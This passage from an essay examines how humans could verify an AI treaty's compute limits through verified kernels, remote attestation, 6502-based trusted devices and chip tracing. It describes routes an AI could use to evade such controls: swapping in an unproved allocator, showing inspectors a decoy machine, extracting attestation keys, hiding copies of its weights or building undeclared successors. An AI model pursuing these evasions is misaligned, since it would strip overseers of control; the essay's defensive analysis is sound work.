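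This result is encouraging for a treaty, because seL4 protected the helicopter without anybody having to verify or even trust the camera software. The humans could put the AI's network in one partition and the allocator in another, and the network could then send requests but not change the counter.

DARPA overstates the result when it writes that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their partition. Fisher reports in *Formal Methods at Scale* that the researchers proved several properties of the whole system, including that its programs used memory safely. But *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that no proof covered the security of the whole system. An informal argument connected the kernel's proofs to the security analysis. The proof of correct start-up covered a model of the start-up program, not its code. The engineers also assumed that the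 encryption was sound and did not consider radio jamming.

The hackers were skilled, but they were a small team with limited time. DARPA says nobody has broken into the system since, including at a public hacking contest, but it is reporting on its own programme. The trials tested the assumptions about the hardware along with everything else, which is the kind of test the reply to Fetzer requires. But they don't show how the same hardware would fare against an attacker far better than any human.

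### Which program the machine has loaded

The AI could deliver a proved allocator and then run a different one. To detect this, the humans can use a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. In *remote attestation*, a processor reports the hash of the program it is running:

1. The processor calculates the program's hash as it loads the program.
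2. An inspector sends the processor a new random number.
3. The processor signs the hash and the random number with a secret key that its manufacturer gave it.
4. The inspector checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the proved program.

The random number stops the AI from replaying an old answer. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, both parties use attestation to check the Airlock before they sign, so it doesn't matter who owns the computer.

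The humans have to trust the manufacturer, which could sign anything, and they have to trust that nobody has extracted the key. In 2018 researchers used a processor fault called Foreshadow to extract attestation keys from Intel chips, and anybody with such a key could forge a report. An AI that had the machines in its own buildings could spend as long as it liked trying to extract a key.

Even an accurate report may cover less than the humans think. If the allocator read its cap from a settings file, its hash would be the same whether the cap was 10,000 or a million, so the hash has to cover the settings too. The report also doesn't show where the processor is. The AI could keep one computer running the proved allocator to answer inspectors, while another controlled the chips. To prevent this, each chip could be designed to start only on an order signed by the allocator that the inspectors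 had checked. The humans would then have to inspect the chips too, to make sure they don't start without one.

The humans could avoid much of this by loading the allocator themselves onto a computer in their own custody. But the AI might not agree, because the humans could then tamper with the allocator and refuse the AI chips that the treaty allows.

### A processor that both sides can examine

Nuclear arms control has had a similar problem for decades. Before a country dismantles a warhead, inspectors want to confirm that it is real. Measuring its radiation can confirm this, but the measurements would reveal design secrets. Engineers have tried to build *information barriers*, devices that make the measurement and show only a pass or a fail. The country has to be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspectors need to know that the country hasn't rigged it.

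Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads* (2019) describes a visit by Russian inspectors to the United States in the early 2000s. The Americans showed them a green light to confirm that some weapon components were real. One of the Russians said this proved only that the Americans had a green light and a battery.

After almost 30 years of research, nobody had built a device for verifying the dismantlement of nuclear weapons that both sides would accept. One American system used five computers, and a later one ran Windows XP. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, blamed a lack of trust in the electronics. They built a device around the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor used in early home computers and arcade games. It has 4,237 transistors, while a modern processor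 has billions. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and built a working copy from separate transistors.

Their device sorts the radiation it detects into 12 ranges of energy. If *Mᵢ* is the count in range *i* and *Tᵢ* is the count from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, the device calculates

(*M*₁ − *T*₁)²/*T*₁ + … + (*M*₁₂ − *T*₁₂)²/*T*₁₂.

A small total means the two objects match. The whole program is about 4,000 bytes, and a measurement takes two or three minutes. In 150 measurements of each, the device clearly distinguished a cobalt source from the same source with a little caesium added. Kütt and Glaser haven't tested it on a real warhead, and they describe it as a proof of concept.

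The chip's age is as useful as its simplicity. Kütt and Glaser argue that nobody in the 1970s could have sabotaged it to defeat a device that no one had imagined. This argument is even stronger for a treaty with a superintelligence, which didn't exist when factories made these chips and may have helped design the newest chips. Somebody could still replace an old chip with a doctored imitation, so Kütt and Glaser plan to use X-ray microscopes to compare chips with the known circuit. They are also considering storing the program on punched cards, since people can read the holes.

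A 6502 processor could easily run the chip allocator. The allocator needs a few dozen bytes of memory, and a 6502 can address 65,536. Even at a million cycles a second, it could handle a request in well under a millisecond. Both sides could examine the processor, the program and the wire that carries the permission to use more chips.

A 6502 couldn't check the long proofs an AI is likely to produce. The Riemann Hypothesis proof took about 100 gigabytes of memory, more than a million times what a 6502 can address. The humans would have to check long proofs on modern computers, preferably several of different designs, and keep the old chips for the small programs that enforce the treaty.

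The design also has to stay simple throughout the negotiations. Glaser says that people kept adding features to earlier devices until no one fully understood them. The parties to an AI treaty would face the same pressure to add features, for example so that the allocator could handle emergencies or several kinds of chip.

### Copies that nobody declared

Even if every declared machine runs the program that the AI proved, the treaty can fail because of machines that nobody declared. The AI may have left a copy of itself in another country before signing, or trained a successor with different weights. The proof covers neither. Attestation and random selection from an incomplete list don't help, because both can only check computers that the inspectors know about.

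A proof can reduce the risk of new copies. If the AI's only connection to the outside world is a small verified program, that program could limit how much data leaves each day. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes. At one gigabyte a day, sending them all would take almost five and a half years. But the limit doesn't affect copies that already exist, and a program much smaller than the weights might be enough to build a successor.

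Arms control offers only a partial precedent. According to Mobility Engineering's *How to Dismantle a Nuclear Bomb*, the United States complied with the START treaty by cutting the wings off B-52 bombers and leaving them in the Arizona desert, where Russia could see them. The treaty required countries to destroy bombers and missiles but not warheads. This was practical because warheads are easier to hide than bombers, but stored warheads could still be stolen or sold.

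An AI's weights are even easier to hide than a warhead, because anyone can copy them and two terabytes fit on a drive the size of a matchbox. The chips that run them are harder to hide, as bombers are. A large AI needs many chips, few companies can make the most advanced ones, and a big data centre uses a noticeable amount of electricity. Inspectors could therefore trace chips from the factory, compare sales records with what they find in data centres, and investigate unexplained power use.

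This kind of inspection works only while a dangerous AI needs a lot of hardware. If a superintelligence designed a successor that could run on a few hundred ordinary computers, inspectors could count every advanced chip in the world and still miss it.
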